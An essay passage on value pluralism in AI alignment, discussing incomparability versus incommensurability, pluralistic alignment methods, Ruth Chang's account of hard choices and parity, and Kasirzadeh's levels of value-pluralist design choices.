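Isaiah Berlin held that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. Spizzirri (2026) argues in *The Specification Trap* that, if Berlin is right, no consistent utility function can completely represent human values, because a utility function puts everything in one order and Berlin denies that such an order exists.

The argument moves from incommensurability to incomparability, two ideas that Chang has done much to distinguish. In *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* (2013), she remarks that philosophers have used "incommensurable" for "a jumble of loosely related ideas". Even if values share no common unit, we may still be able to rank every option. For a finite number of options, any complete and consistent ranking has a utility function, since we can number the options from worst to best. *Understanding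 incomparability versus incommensurability in relation to RLHF*, a forum post, applies the same distinction to helpfulness and harmfulness.

Spizzirri would be right about options that really are incomparable, because a single utility function always ranks one option above the other or ranks them equally. But a set of utility functions can represent a ranking that leaves some options incomparable. One option counts as better only if every function in the set ranks it higher, as in the earlier example where a unit of friendship was worth between 1 and 1.5 units of enjoyment to Ana.

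Spizzirri replies that this only postpones the problem. When the system has to act, it must apply a hidden weighting, choose arbitrarily or ask a person every time. He thinks a system that chooses arbitrarily can't claim to be aligned with human values. That seems too strong, because if the cabin and the party are incomparable for Ana, an assistant that books either one has not booked her a worse weekend than she could have had.

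Arbitrary choices are riskier when there are several in a row. Suppose the party is incomparable with the cabin whether the cabin's breakfast is good or bad. An assistant might give up Ana's booking at the cabin with the good breakfast so that she can go to the party, and then swap the party for the cabin with the bad breakfast. Each swap looks permissible, but Ana ends up worse off than she began. The assistant can avoid this by remembering what it has given up and never accepting anything worse.

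It is also difficult for a system to tell that two options are incomparable. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that agents that optimise several objectives at once are structurally unable to identify incommensurability. Such agents typically look for options that no other option beats on every objective. The cabin and the party would both qualify whether there was a correct weight for quiet that the agent did not know or no correct weight at all.

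### Whether pluralism means variation between groups

Many papers on alignment use "pluralism" for differences between people. Smart and colleagues write that pluralism recognises that values are culturally relative. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, is mainly concerned with developers, users, regulators and others whose values conflict, and with who gets to decide what counts as aligned enough. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) begins with Mason's account of irreducible values and then lists three ways of putting pluralism into practice that are about people's different answers:

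- Overton pluralism, where a model presents the full range of reasonable answers;
- steerable pluralism, where it can adopt a particular perspective on request;
- distributional pluralism, where its answers vary in the same proportions as those of some population.

A committed hedonist could use all three. Suppose happiness is the only basic value in the example with outputs A and B. A model that always gives output B produces a mean happiness of 6.6. A steerable model that gives A to the majority and B to the minority produces 7.2, the best possible result. So does a model that shows everyone both outputs, if people can pick the one that suits them without losing any happiness in choosing. A distributional model that gives everyone A 60 per cent of the time and B 40 per cent of the time produces only 5.04. The hedonist would favour steering and advise against matching the population, purely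 on grounds of happiness.

Tests of steering are useful, but they do not measure whether values are plural. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026) measured how well a language model could predict the opinions of people in a given country or American political group from a set of examples. When the model labelled the examples itself, by looking for the answers that fitted together best, it predicted national opinions correctly 71.7 per cent of the time, compared with 71.2 per cent when the labels came from survey data. The correct answer for a country was the most common one among its people, so a model could score perfectly while misrepresenting everyone who answered differently. A model could also predict every group's opinions well and still be of little use to a person who had to choose between being honest and being kind.

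### Choices that make values

All these methods assume that a person's values already exist and only need to be estimated, but Ruth Chang disagrees. In *Human in the Loop!*, she defines a hard choice as one between options that can be compared, although neither is better and they are not equally good. She calls such options "on a par". According to Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), she accepts that one length must be greater than, less than or equal to another, but denies that this is true of values.

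Chang thinks that people can respond to a hard choice by committing themselves, an idea she presented in Oxford in 2025 and which Cheng describes in *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*. When you commit to some feature of an option, you make that option more valuable for you. You can also drift, which means taking an option without committing to it. If Ana decides to be someone who turns up for her friends, that decision may make the party the better choice for her. Records of her earlier weekends would then be a poor guide to what she now has reason to do. A machine might predict the commitment, but Chang argues that if the person has not actually made it, the machine's values will differ from the person's.

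Chang therefore wants AI systems to recognise hard choices and hand them to people. According to *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, her research group is developing this for recruitment. When two candidates are on a par, the system would alert the hiring committee. Its members would decide what matters most, and their decision would also shape how the system handles later cases. The project was funded for one year and uses simplified models. Chang also objects that current AI design replaces values with stand-ins that make no mention of value, such as a job applicant's resemblance to a company's existing employees. She argues that no stand-in of this kind will track a value across a wide range of circumstances.

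The proposal gives people a say where existing data is least able to settle a question, without requiring them to approve every decision. But hard choices are difficult to detect from behaviour. If Ana picks the cabin half the time, a standard reward model will score the two outings equally. Improving the cabin's breakfast is again the natural test of whether they really are equally good. Even if they are, though, someone who chooses erratically would pick the improved cabin only slightly more than half the time, so it would take a great many choices, or a conversation with Ana, to tell equally good options from a hard choice.

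How people should treat options on a par is also controversial. Chang says that tossing a coin is always permissible between incomparable options but never permissible, on the basis of how the options relate to one another, in a hard choice. This seems right for decisions about marriage but much less so for decisions about breakfast, though her Oxford talk gave choosing between cereal and a doughnut as an example of a hard choice. Hard choices do not require foundational pluralism, since they could also arise between different realisers of a single basic value.

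### Who chooses the method

Someone has to decide which comparisons to collect, whose to collect and how to combine them. *Plurality of Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) divides these decisions into two levels. First-order choices put a particular account of values into practice. Kasirzadeh's 2024 talk on the same framework, *Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment*, gives examples of these choices, including what developers count as a value, which population they consult, whether they measure preferences or rely on principles, and how they resolve conflicts. Second-order choices concern who has the legitimate authority to make the first-order ones, and by what process.

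In the example with outputs A and B, ranking by the share of comparisons won and ranking by mean happiness are rival first-order choices. If the developers choose between them by accepting their software's default, they have also made a second-order choice, probably without noticing. The majority gains from one rule and the minority from the other, so neither group is a neutral judge of which to use.

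Kasirzadeh warns of "pluralistic value-washing", in which superficial variety hides a monist approach. For example, a chatbot that could adopt the outlook of fifty countries might still have been trained in every case to raise a single measure of user satisfaction. Distinguishing the two levels of value pluralism makes her warning more precise, because such a chatbot would be pluralist at the level of choice but monist at the foundational level. That position is coherent and might even be correct, so the developers would be misleading people only if they claimed that the chatbot respected several basic values.

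Kasirzadeh also argues that there is no single correct way to implement pluralism, and that treating it as a universally good approach contradicts pluralist principles. A foundational pluralist can disagree, since someone can believe both that liberty and equality are basic values and that one procedure for weighing them is better than all the others. Independently of this argument, she proposes that developers publish "value cards", based on the components of her framework, so that outsiders can keep track of the choices behind a system presented as pluralist.
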